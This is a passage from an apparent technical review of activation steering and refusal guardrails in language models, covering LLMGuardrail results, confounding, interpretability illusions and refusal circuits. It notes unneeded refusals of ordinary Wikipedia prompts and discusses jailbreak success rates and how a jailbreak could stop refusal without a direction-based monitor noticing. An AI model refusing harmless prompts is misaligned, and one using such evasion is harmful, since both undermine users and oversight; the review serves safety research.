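That benchmark was ToxiGen, which contains toxic and benign sentences about minority groups. AdvBench contains harmful instructions, and BOLD contains prompts from Wikipedia. The table shows results for Llama2-7b. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while DPO and PPO train it on preferences between answers. In this study, GPT-4 supplied those preferences.

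| Version | Toxic outputs, ToxiGen | Toxic outputs, AdvBench | Refusals, BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.57% | 34.42% | 0.45% |
| LLMGuardrail | 13.01% | 19.15% | 8.00% |
| Without the debiasing loss | 25.35% | 21.34% | 5.77% |
| Without layer choice by probe | 15.52% | 21.47% | 7.68% |
| Without the prediction loss | 49.00% | 35.57% | 0.33% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.79% | 32.08% | 2.27% |
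| DPO | 18.02% | 20.92% | 6.34% |
| PPO | 13.52% | 18.36% | 7.85% |

LLMGuardrail did about as well as PPO and needed no preference data or reward model. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, PPO produced more true answers (51.62% against 42.31%) but fewer informative ones (77.59% against 95.60%).

Removing the debiasing loss erased 12.3 of the 30.6 points gained on ToxiGen, but only 2.2 of the 15.3 gained on AdvBench. With 500 prompts, 2.2 points is about 11 answers, which could be due to chance. The ToxiGen result is better evidence that the loss helps, though it does not show that the loss helps by removing topic bias.

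Some of the fall in toxicity also comes with unneeded refusals. Chu and colleagues count more refusals on BOLD as an improvement, but a prompt taken from Wikipedia usually gives no reason to refuse. In another model, Vicuna-7b, refusals on BOLD rose from 35.00% to 59.55%. The guardrail may therefore be making models refuse more in general, as strong steering did in the study by Joad and colleagues.

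### Does the topic cancel?

Suppose the reading along the direction of interest is

2s + c

where s is +1 for "love" and −1 for "hate", and c is the topic's own push, +1 for weddings and −1 for taxes. The two wedding prompts give 3 and −1, and the two tax prompts give 1 and −3. The paired difference is 4 for both topics. The topic affects every activation here, yet it has no effect on the steering vector.

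Now let the steering word and the topic interact:

2s + c + sc

The wedding prompts give 4 and −2, a difference of 6. The tax prompts give 0 and −2, a difference of 2. In general the difference is 4 + 2c, so it depends on the topic.

Both formulas have the same causal graph, S → R ← C, because a graph shows what the causes are but not whether their effects are additive. In the second case, the steering word's effect varies with topic, which epidemiologists call effect modification. This is not confounding by Chu and colleagues' definition, because the pairing ensures that no arrow points into S, so there is no backdoor path from S to R. The differences of 6 for weddings and 2 for taxes are both true effects of the steering word.

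Balancing the topics removes confounding by topic, but if the effect itself varies with the topic, balancing only determines which average the researcher gets. A sample with 90% weddings gives an average of 5.6, which suits users who mostly discuss weddings but is far too high for a question about taxes. No single vector is right for both topics. *IDEEA* (2026) instead makes the steering vector depend on the input, by matching activations to clusters.

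An interaction between s and c can also put topic content into the vector. If the activation has two entries, (2s, c + sc), the paired difference is (4, 2c). Its average over the sample with 90% weddings is (4, 1.6), so the second entry carries wedding content even though every pair was perfectly matched. Chu and colleagues are right that matched pairs can yield an impure vector, but their graph does not distinguish this case from the harmless one.

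Their probe result cannot either, because without a steering prompt the probe measures something like c, which is present in both formulas. A better test would measure how much the paired differences vary from topic to topic. Their design is well suited to this test because it puts opposite steering prompts before the same semantic prompt.

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how to make such a test precise. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts about a conference scheduled between, for example, January 13 and March 13, and asked when an equally long period starting on May 13 would end. They varied the three months independently, which let them split each activation exactly into a mean, a part for each month alone, and a part for each combination of months. The same split would isolate sc in the second formula above if the topics'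 pushes average zero.

The interaction between the first two months encodes the length of the period. Deleting it around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, while deleting either of the other two pairwise interactions made little difference, even though they were also highly structured. So even if paired differences vary with topic, a researcher has to check whether that variation affects the later layers.

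Other matched-pair experiments suggest that steering effects do vary with the input. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes an ideal case in which every pair has the same difference, as in the first formula, but real data can be far from this. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* recorded activations for the same question with opposite answers appended, so the question could not be a confounder. In the datasets that were hardest to steer, the individual differences were widely scattered, and some were perpendicular to the average. Steering moved 3% to 50% of examples the wrong way, depending on the dataset. Topic may not be the only reason for this variation, because the answer words can also change from pair to pair.

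Even after debiasing, LLMGuardrail's steering vector had uneven effects across groups. Chu and colleagues computed the vector from ToxiGen examples about women and applied it to other groups. In Llama2-7b, toxic outputs about Black people fell from 35.20% to 8.13%, and those about Latino people fell from 69.66% to 42.62%. This is only weak evidence that the correct vector differs between groups, because the same shift in activations could have unequal effects if the groups start at different distances from the point of refusal.

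### When topic tracks the label

True confounding occurs when the two sets of prompts cover different topics. Suppose that, in the first formula, all the positive prompts are about weddings and all the negative ones are about taxes. The averages are then 3 and −3, so the difference is 6 instead of 4, and the extra 2 comes entirely from the topic.

Refusal directions are often exposed to this problem. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, took their harmful and harmless instructions from existing datasets, which may not cover the same subjects. The diagnosis of confounding therefore fits an ordinary refusal direction better than it fits the matched pairs for which Chu and colleagues proposed it.

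In image generation, if the prompts used to find an age direction include "young woman" and "old man", steering towards old age also changes the person's gender, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026). The paper's remedy is to generate balanced pairs.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a reasoning task, where a model labels the relation between two sentences as entailment or contradiction. On contradiction items, the model almost always succeeded by answering "contradiction" and failed by answering "entailment". So a vector built from successes and failures would capture a preference between labels, whether or not it captured any reasoning. One proposed solution is to balance the classes within each group.

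In the most direct test, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic imbalance (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*). They computed vectors for ten concepts, first from data with a natural mix of topics and then from equally large sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic cluster. They scored the steered text on a scale from 0 to 2 for concept expression, instruction following and fluency.

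With skewed data, the score of an ordinary mean-based vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the planted topic direction reached 0.849. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583. Because the researchers created the imbalance themselves, this is good causal evidence that topic can contaminate a steering vector and make it less effective.

Xenos and colleagues also tested a correction that needs no topic labels. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions where activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts. With skewed data, the corrected vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction. The experiment supports the diagnosis for unbalanced data, but it did not include matched pairs. Xenos and colleagues note that pairing can cancel shared features, although systematic differences in topic,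 style or length may remain.

A formal result from Bodin and colleagues fits the same pattern. In their analysis, unsuitable examples shift each group's average activation, and the error in the steering vector is the difference between the two shifts, so it is zero if both groups shift equally.

### Cleaning a vector after the fact

Researchers have also tried to remove unrelated content from a vector after computing it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) matched activations from unsafe answers with the most similar activations from safe ones and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The "unsafe" vector contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This shows that one vector can combine several concepts, but it doesn't establish whether the extra components came from confounding,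 an interaction, or a real difference between safe and unsafe answers.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used just 50 matched pairs per behaviour. A language model judged more than 93.6% of the features in the resulting vectors irrelevant to the behaviour. That percentage counts weak and strong features equally, so it does not measure how much of each vector's length is noise. Subtracting irrelevant features and adding missing relevant ones raised the success rate for inducing sycophancy from 20% to 34%, or from 10 to 17 of the 50 test questions. Because the refinement did both, these scores alone do not show how much the removal contributed.

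Small samples can contaminate a vector even when the pairs are matched. If c has a standard deviation of 1 across topics, the average difference in the second formula will typically be off by 2/√50, or about 0.28, for 50 randomly chosen topics. The first formula doesn't have this error because c cancels within every pair.

A steering vector may have unwanted effects even when the way it was found is not confounded. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied cases in which steering towards one behaviour also induced another. The researchers removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector at every layer, but the edited vector could still induce both behaviours. Overlap between the two directions therefore cannot fully explain the side effect. Later layers may link the behaviours, in which case a better extraction method would not separate them.

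### The explanation score

LLMGuardrail's causal analysis covers how prompts produce the steering vector. Because the researchers choose the steering prompt, the difference within a matched pair is a causal effect of the prompt on activations, but how the activations affect the answer is a separate question.

The "explainable" part of the method is a score for each token the model generates. The score is the dot product of the steering vector and the token's activation, each averaged over the chosen layers. Chu and colleagues shade the text by score and treat the lowest-scoring tokens as the main signs of an undesired attribute.

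This reading is associational, like that of a linear probe. In the safe sentence "I can't help you build a bomb", the token "bomb" might score low because its activation reflects a dangerous subject. The score also doubles if the activation doubles in length, even if its direction stays the same. If the score is computed after steering with β = 2, it will be about three times as high because the guardrail tripled the component being measured. Testing whether a low reading contributed to the answer would require changing the reading at that token and seeing whether the rest of the answer changed.

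Chu and colleagues also tested Vicuna-7b against four kinds of jailbreak. The guardrail reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 16.20% to 2.91% and that of the AutoDAN attack from 74.06% to 56.28%. To explain the improvement, they plotted activations from layer 7 with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane and is designed to keep similar vectors close together. Jailbreak prompts lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, and the guardrail moved them into the unsafe region.

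The plot confirms that the guardrail changed the activations, as designed, but not that their new position caused later layers to produce a refusal. The paper reports no activation patching or other experiment that traces the change from layer 7 to the output.

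## Whether steering uses the model's ordinary computation

An intervention can change behaviour through parts of the network that no normal prompt activates. In that case, the fourth premise of the argument from control to mechanism, that the model's own computation uses the direction, is false even if the steering works reliably. If Chu and colleagues had traced the change they made at layer 7 all the way to a refusal, they would have explained their guardrail, but the model might still refuse ordinary harmful requests by a different route.

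### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied subspace patching, which copies only the reading along a chosen direction from one run into another. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces the activation h with

h + (p′ − p)v

where p is the reading of h along v and p′ is the reading from the other run.

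Consider a component whose activation has two entries, in a model that refuses when the score

s = r + 2h₂

is positive. Here r comes from the rest of the model and is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The entry h₁ always equals r, but no later layer uses it. The entry h₂ is 0 for every request, although changing it would change the score. A harmful request therefore gives the activation (1, 0) and a harmless one (−1, 0), and the component plays no part in the decision.

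A researcher now patches values from the harmful run into the harmless one. Copying h₁, h₂ or the whole activation has no effect, because h₂ is 0 in both runs and no later layer uses h₁. But the component along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71) is 0.71 in the harmful run and −0.71 in the harmless one, so patching only that component adds 1.41v, or (1, 1). The activation becomes (0, 1) and the score becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as for a harmful request.

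Makelov and colleagues call the direction of h₁ causally disconnected and the direction of h₂ dormant. The diagonal correlates with harm because of h₁ and affects the output because of h₂. They call this an interpretability illusion because the patch seems to change a variable the model uses in its computation but actually activates a dormant pathway.

A difference in means would avoid this problem. In the example it is (2, 0), and adding it does not change the output. The risk is greater for methods that search for a direction by its effect on the output, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

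Makelov and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the task of choosing between two names to test for the illusion in a real model. They used DAS to find directions that would make the model behave as if the names had traded places. One direction was in the hidden activation of the layer 8 perceptron, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The perceptron maps this activation from 3,072 dimensions down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. The other direction was in the residual stream just after that layer.

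The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Perceptron, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

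Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later layer, so in that column the researchers removed the part that cannot affect where the Name Mover heads attend.

Without its disconnected part, the perceptron direction loses most of its effect, as the diagonal would, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. The researchers also found a stronger direction after replacing the perceptron layer's weights with random numbers, so this kind of effect doesn't have to depend on anything the layer has learned. Everything earlier layers contribute at a token's position passes through the residual stream there, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. Because refusal directions usually lie in the residual stream, this illusion is a smaller threat to them than to directions inside a perceptron.

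### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part can make even a correct direction look illusory. Their demonstration uses a small network from Makelov's paper, which turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then into the output

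y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x

This is the earlier example with r moved inside the component as a third entry. Both groups treat h₃ as carrying the signal. But the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues use this remainder to patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

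That figure depends on the scale of the remainder, which has length 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes the test. The diagonal (0.71, 0.71, 0) also passes, because in this network the remainder of any direction that affects the output is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot identify the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

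In the version with two entries, the test works. Removing the disconnected part of the diagonal leaves only h₂, and patching h₂ has no effect. The two networks make the same decisions and differ only in whether r counts as part of the component. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their claim depends on where the boundaries between components are drawn. They defend the usual boundaries by citing evidence that attention heads and perceptrons do different kinds of work.

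Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the perceptron direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing relevant. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so it is significant if patching a single component consistently removes about half of the logit difference. The average logit difference here is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Halving a difference that large changes the probabilities much more than in Wu's example, so Makelov and colleagues have the better case on this point.

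Makelov and colleagues also found apparent illusions in a second experiment, on factual recall. The objection to this experiment is stronger, because they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply force one particular answer.

The two groups agree that directions like the diagonal will be common, and both found that the residual stream after layer 8 contains information about the names' positions. Wu and colleagues reasonably regard the diagonal as a fact about the geometry of representations, but for a guardrail, what matters in practice is what the direction predicts. In the two-entry example, the reading along the diagonal predicts refusal and patching it changes refusal, so the diagonal passes both usual tests. Yet a jailbreak that lowered r without changing h₁ would stop the refusal without changing the reading of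 a monitor on the diagonal.

### States that no prompt produces

A steering vector can produce activations that no prompt would, even when it is applied in the residual stream. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors, reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. All three shifted activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

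Even a patch made entirely from natural values can produce an activation outside the natural range. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

An unnatural state may be harmless, because a change that later layers do not respond to cannot affect the output. For example, if they respond only to whether an entry is positive or negative, changing it from 5 to 2 makes no difference, even if no prompt produces a 2 alongside the other entries.

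Trouble starts when the new state activates a pathway that is silent on every natural input. Grant and colleagues give a numerical example with a difference in means, which is easy to restate in terms of refusal. An activation with four entries feeds three units, each of which outputs 0 when its sum is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

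The model refuses if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. It refuses two kinds of request, one with activations (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only u₁, and one with activations (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only u₂. It answers two other kinds, with activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), because they activate no unit. No natural request activates u₃.

The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first harmless activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Then u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5, so the model refuses through a unit it never otherwise uses. Adding the same vector to the second harmless activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates only u₁, one of the ordinary units. Steering succeeds both times, but someone who saw only the 100% success rate would not know that the two refusals have different causes.

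Grant and colleagues propose a check that moves the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural activations from the refused class. The refusal then disappears, which they take as confirmation that it came from the unnatural state. But the check is too strict in this example, because it also rejects the steered refusal that went through an ordinary unit. Both steered activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the activations for the two refused requests, and the model does not refuse there.

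Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that a hidden pathway can have delayed consequences. The same intervention gives the intended result in one context and a third, unintended result in another. A steering guardrail could likewise pass all its tests and then fail in a longer conversation. Finding all such cases would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

Unnatural states are a serious objection to the claim that the model ordinarily refuses using the steered direction. If a developer claims only that steering controls refusal, unnatural states are not in themselves an objection, because the guardrail will produce the same kind of state in use.

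Training interventions to stay close to natural activations partly addresses this problem. Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training objective that penalizes distance from natural activations. This reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model while preserving its accuracy under patching. In an artificial task, a related penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and directions with smaller distances worked better on classes outside their training data. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

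### Tracing a steered refusal through the network

Measuring distance shows that steering may have activated an unusual pathway, but not which pathway it used. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced the pathway for refusal in three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

Activation patching usually compares two prompts and examines one predicted word. Here, both runs use the same prompt and differ only in whether the researchers add the steering vector, and the effect extends over a whole answer.

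1. Generate an answer with steering, always choosing the most probable token.
2. Run the model on the prompt and this fixed answer twice, once with steering and once without, so that both runs have the same words before every position.
3. At each position, compare the token that each run ranks first. Skip the position if they agree.
4. Where they differ, take the logit of the steered run's token minus the logit of the unsteered run's token as the metric.
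5. For every connection between components, estimate how much the metric would rise if the unsteered run received that connection's value from the steered run. Average over positions and answers.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with the unsteered answers as the fixed text. They included only cases where steering had turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse, so the circuits describe successful steering and may not explain its failures.

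A connection runs from the output of one component to an input of a later one. Qwen has 195,865 of them from the steering layer on, and patching each one separately would take too long. Cheng and colleagues therefore use gradients, which measure how steeply the metric changes with a small change in an activation:

effect ≈ (change in the earlier component's output) · (average gradient at the later component's input)

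A single gradient can give an inaccurate estimate of the effect of a large change. If the metric is z² and steering moves z from 0 to 1, the gradient at z = 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but the true effect is 1. Cheng and colleagues average the gradient over ten steering strengths, from near zero to near full strength. For z², the gradients at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 average exactly 1, which equals the true effect.

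The approximation serves only to rank the connections. To test a circuit made from the top-ranked ones, the researchers steered the model while resetting every other connection to its unsteered value. They measured faithfulness as

(metric with circuit only − metric unsteered) / (metric fully steered − metric unsteered)

and counted a circuit as faithful if it reached 0.85.

| Model | Connections from the steering layer on | Connections in a faithful circuit | Share |
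|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

As a control in Gemma and Llama, random circuits with twice as many connections recovered less than 10% of the effect. This control is fairly weak because much of the signal has to pass through chains of connections. If a random fifth of the connections remain, a chain of three has only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of surviving.

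A better control used all the connections outside the circuit together and recovered almost none of the effect, which is evidence against a complete backup route elsewhere in the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores include interaction effects, so some outside connections may still matter in combination with the circuit. The researchers found and tested the circuits on prompts from the same two test sets, so a circuit might do somewhat worse on other prompts.

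### Different vectors, one circuit

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference in means with two vectors that they trained by gradient descent. One raises the probability of desired answers, and the other raises it relative to that of contrasting answers. The cosine similarity between pairs of vectors was only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits were nearly the same. About 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. A random circuit of the larger size would contain at most about 15% of them, since the largest circuits compared had 14.5% of all connections.

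The circuits were also interchangeable in use. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the steering effect of the others.

This helps explain why many different directions can each control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. The directions may all influence the output through the same later components, in which case counting them would greatly overstate the number of mechanisms.

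However, the vectors were not fully independent. Cheng and colleagues trained the two learned vectors using compliant answers to harmful requests, and they generated these answers by steering with the difference in means. Some similarity between the circuits may therefore come from the shared training data. They also applied all three vectors at the same layer.

A more important gap is that the study steered only refusal. A vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as the language of the answer, might depend on many of the same connections. If it did, the circuit would be a general route from that layer to the output, and we could learn little about refusal in particular from the overlap. Steering a second behaviour at the same layer would show whether this is the case.

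### Why attention scores hardly matter

In an attention head, the attention scores, computed from queries and keys, determine how much each earlier position contributes, and the values determine what information those positions supply. Cheng and colleagues tested these two functions separately, using the difference in means. At each step of the answer, they ran the model without steering, saved the attention scores, and reused them in the steered run.

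The table shows the average loss in steering success across the three models, for steering towards refusal and away from it.

| Change to the steered run | Average loss, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Attention scores fixed at unsteered values | 8.83 |
| Vector's direct contribution to the perceptrons removed | 45.17 |
| Vector's direct contribution to attention values removed | 47.00 |
| Attention values fixed at unsteered values | 64.00 |

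Steering refusal works mainly by changing what the heads transmit and what the perceptrons receive, and barely depends on changing where the heads attend. In Llama's circuit for the difference in means, 44% of the connections lead to queries or keys, which determine where heads attend, but only 7.5% of the 1,000 strongest do. By contrast, the circuit for choosing between two names depends on redirecting the Name Movers' attention.

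The researchers added the same vector at every position, which explains part of this result because a head's attention scores always sum to 1. Suppose steering adds 3 units to each of two positions. A head with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3 extra units, and a head with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 also receives 3. If only the first position had the extra units, the heads would receive 2.7 and 0.6. Cheng and colleagues' own derivation also shows that, apart from a scaling factor, the vector's direct contribution to a head's output is the same wherever the head attends.

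In an ordinary harmful request, the evidence of harm comes from particular words, and attention has to carry it to the position where the answer begins. Attention scores could therefore matter much more for ordinary refusal than for steered refusal. In the experiment, steering could also still indirectly influence where the heads attended, because the unsteered run that supplied the scores included the words already generated under steering.

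To find out what the heads transmit, the researchers passed the steering vector through each head's value weights and converted the result into vocabulary tokens. For one head in Gemma, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Such words appeared even for vectors that produced nothing recognisable when converted without passing through a head. This evidence is suggestive, because the published figures show hand-picked words from each head's top 20 and the full lists also contain unrelated fragments.

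### Thinning the vectors

The researchers also tested how many entries of a steering vector matter. They estimated each entry's influence from the same averaged gradients and set the least influential entries to zero. Most of the steering effect remained after they set about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. The remaining entries overlapped between the three vectors more than expected by chance.

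Much of this thinning does not require a causal analysis. Most of the effect remained after removing up to about 80% of the entries, starting with those closest to zero, or up to about 40% at random. The gradients help mainly in choosing among the remaining fifth.

Removing entries from a steering vector also does not necessarily bring it closer to the model's ordinary computation. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On general text, Gemma's perplexity was 12.84 without steering, 17.63 with the full vector and 20.07 with 84% of the vector's entries removed. So even the full vector disturbs computation unrelated to refusal, and removing most of its entries disturbed it more.

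### Does ordinary refusal take the same path?

The study gives good evidence about how steering produces its effect after the vector enters the residual stream, but the model may take a different path when it refuses without steering. The steered and unsteered runs are identical before the steering layer, so comparing them cannot show how the model detects that a request is harmful. After that layer, the method traces the changes the vector causes, which may not match the differences in how the model processes harmful and harmless requests.

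Steering plausibly uses some of the model's ordinary computation, because the difference in means is an average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Some of the data also involves ordinary refusal. The model normally refuses harmful prompts without steering, and the circuit includes connections through which steering stops that refusal.

But an intervention can stop a refusal through connections that did not produce it. In the two-entry example, patching the diagonal's reading from a harmless run into a harmful one changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The score falls from 1 to −1 and the refusal stops. The change acts entirely through h₂, which did not contribute to the refusal.

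For a more direct test, researchers could run matched harmful and harmless requests through the unsteered model, patch between them, and check whether the same tenth of the connections recovers most of the difference in refusal. A high overlap would support the fourth premise for the later layers. If the ordinary circuit instead depended heavily on connections to queries and keys, steering would bypass an important part of it.

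Attribution graphs start instead with an unsteered model and a particular prompt. Each graph identifies features that are active on the prompt and maps how they influence one another and the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its refusals of harmful requests.

This is closer to what the fourth premise requires, since the graph describes a run in which nobody has added a vector. But the graphs only partly trace the model's intermediate steps, and the researchers use them to generate hypotheses, which they then test by perturbing the model. Those perturbations can also create unnatural states. Grant and colleagues point to published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

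The two lines of work also cannot be matched connection by connection, because Cheng and colleagues' circuits average over many answers from three small open models, while an attribution graph describes one prompt in a different model. To show that steered and ordinary refusals share a path, researchers would have to trace both in the same model, on the same requests. Further training could strengthen, weaken or reroute either path, so developers would have to repeat the comparison for each new version.

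## Causal abstraction: when a direction counts as a variable

Comparing steered and ordinary refusals connection by connection could show that they take the same path through the network, but not what information the path carries. Causal abstraction tests a claim about that information. A researcher writes down a small algorithm that the network might be carrying out, predicts what each intervention would do if it were, and checks the predictions on the network.

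### Two models and a map between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a relation between two structural causal models. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are the entries of its activations. The high-level model is the proposed algorithm, which has only a few variables, each with a meaning people can understand.

An alignment connects the two by assigning each high-level variable a group of low-level variables and a function that converts the group's activations into a value of that variable. The groups do not overlap, and low-level variables outside them play no role in the algorithm.

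The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network, let it run and translate its state into high-level terms. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. For every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart,

τ(network under i) = algorithm under ω(i)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. This agreement alone does not establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. The alignment adds that information by giving each variable its own group.

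In practice, researchers mostly test interchange interventions, a term Geiger and colleagues treat as a synonym for activation patching. The researchers take the activations assigned to one variable from a run on a source input and use them to replace those in a run on a base input. Unlike in the patching experiments described earlier, they also make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives a predicted answer for every pair of inputs.

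### A guardrail with two variables

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests but will classify harmful text for a moderator. Let H be 1 if the text is harmful, and let E be 1 if the user only wants it classified. The proposed algorithm refuses when H = 1 and E = 0, and otherwise complies.

The base input is "Is this text harmful: 'How do I greet a guest?'" (H = 0, E = 1), and the model complies. The source input is "How do I poison a guest?" (H = 1, E = 0), and the model refuses. Replacing only H in the base run with its value from the source run gives H = 1 and E = 1, so the algorithm predicts that the model will still comply.

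Now suppose the researcher finds a direction that only writes "refuse" into the later layers. Its reading is high on the source input, so copying that reading into the base run produces a refusal. The direction fails the test, even though adding and removing it might control refusal perfectly.

This pair of inputs cannot rule out a direction that does nothing, since the model would comply anyway. To rule one out, the researcher can use "How do I greet a guest?" as the base (H = 0, E = 0) and "Is this text harmful: 'How do I poison a guest?'" as the source (H = 1, E = 1). The model complies with both, but swapping the source's H into the base gives H = 1 and E = 0, so the algorithm predicts a refusal.

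Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[network(b ← s) = algorithm(b ← s)]

Here b ← s means running base b with the variable's value from source s, and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA only measures how well the algorithm describes the model's ordinary behaviour.

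H and E have four combinations of values, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. The table shows the results if each pair counts equally.

| What the swap transfers | Base H = 0, E = 1; source H = 1, E = 0 | Base H = 0, E = 0; source H = 1, E = 1 | IIA over 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of H, as predicted | comply | refuse | 100% |
| The decision to refuse | refuse | comply | 75% |
| Nothing | comply | comply | 75% |

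Even a swap with no effect achieves an IIA of 75% here. A score therefore means little without a baseline, and the test set needs many pairs for which the competing hypotheses predict different answers.

### Learning where the variable is

A network may store H in entries that it also uses for other variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the network has rotated the axes of two variables by 20°, so both variables share the same two entries. If the variables are H and E, the harmless text to classify has the activation (0.34, 0.94) and the harmful request has (0.94, −0.34). Copying the first entry of the harmful request's activation into the harmless text's activation gives (0.94, 0.94), which corresponds to H = 0.56 and E = 1.20, values that no input has. Copying the reading along the direction (0.94, −0.34) instead gives (1.28, 0.60), which corresponds to H = 1 and E =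 1.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples.

1. Choose a base and a source, and run the algorithm with the swap to get the expected answer.
2. Run the network on both inputs up to a chosen layer, and rotate the two activations with the same matrix.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated activation with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
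4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the expected answer becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

With k = 1, this is the subspace patch that Makelov and colleagues studied. After training, researchers measure IIA on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. Inspecting its weights did not reveal how it did this, but a learned rotation aligned it with an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results.

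### What the framework implies about steering

A successful interchange analysis also gives the researcher a way to control the model. Anyone who knows where the model represents H can make it refuse a harmless request by inserting the value of H from a harmful one.

Geiger and colleagues stress that the reverse does not hold. Steering can change an activation that has the same value on every input, such as the dormant entry in the previous section's two-entry example, but a swap would leave that activation unchanged.

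Steering can still fit into the framework if one defines ω on steering interventions instead of interchange interventions. The high-level model then describes how to control the network. Geiger and colleagues say this analysis will not uncover how the network reasons.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a distinction much like the one between H and the decision to refuse. They studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

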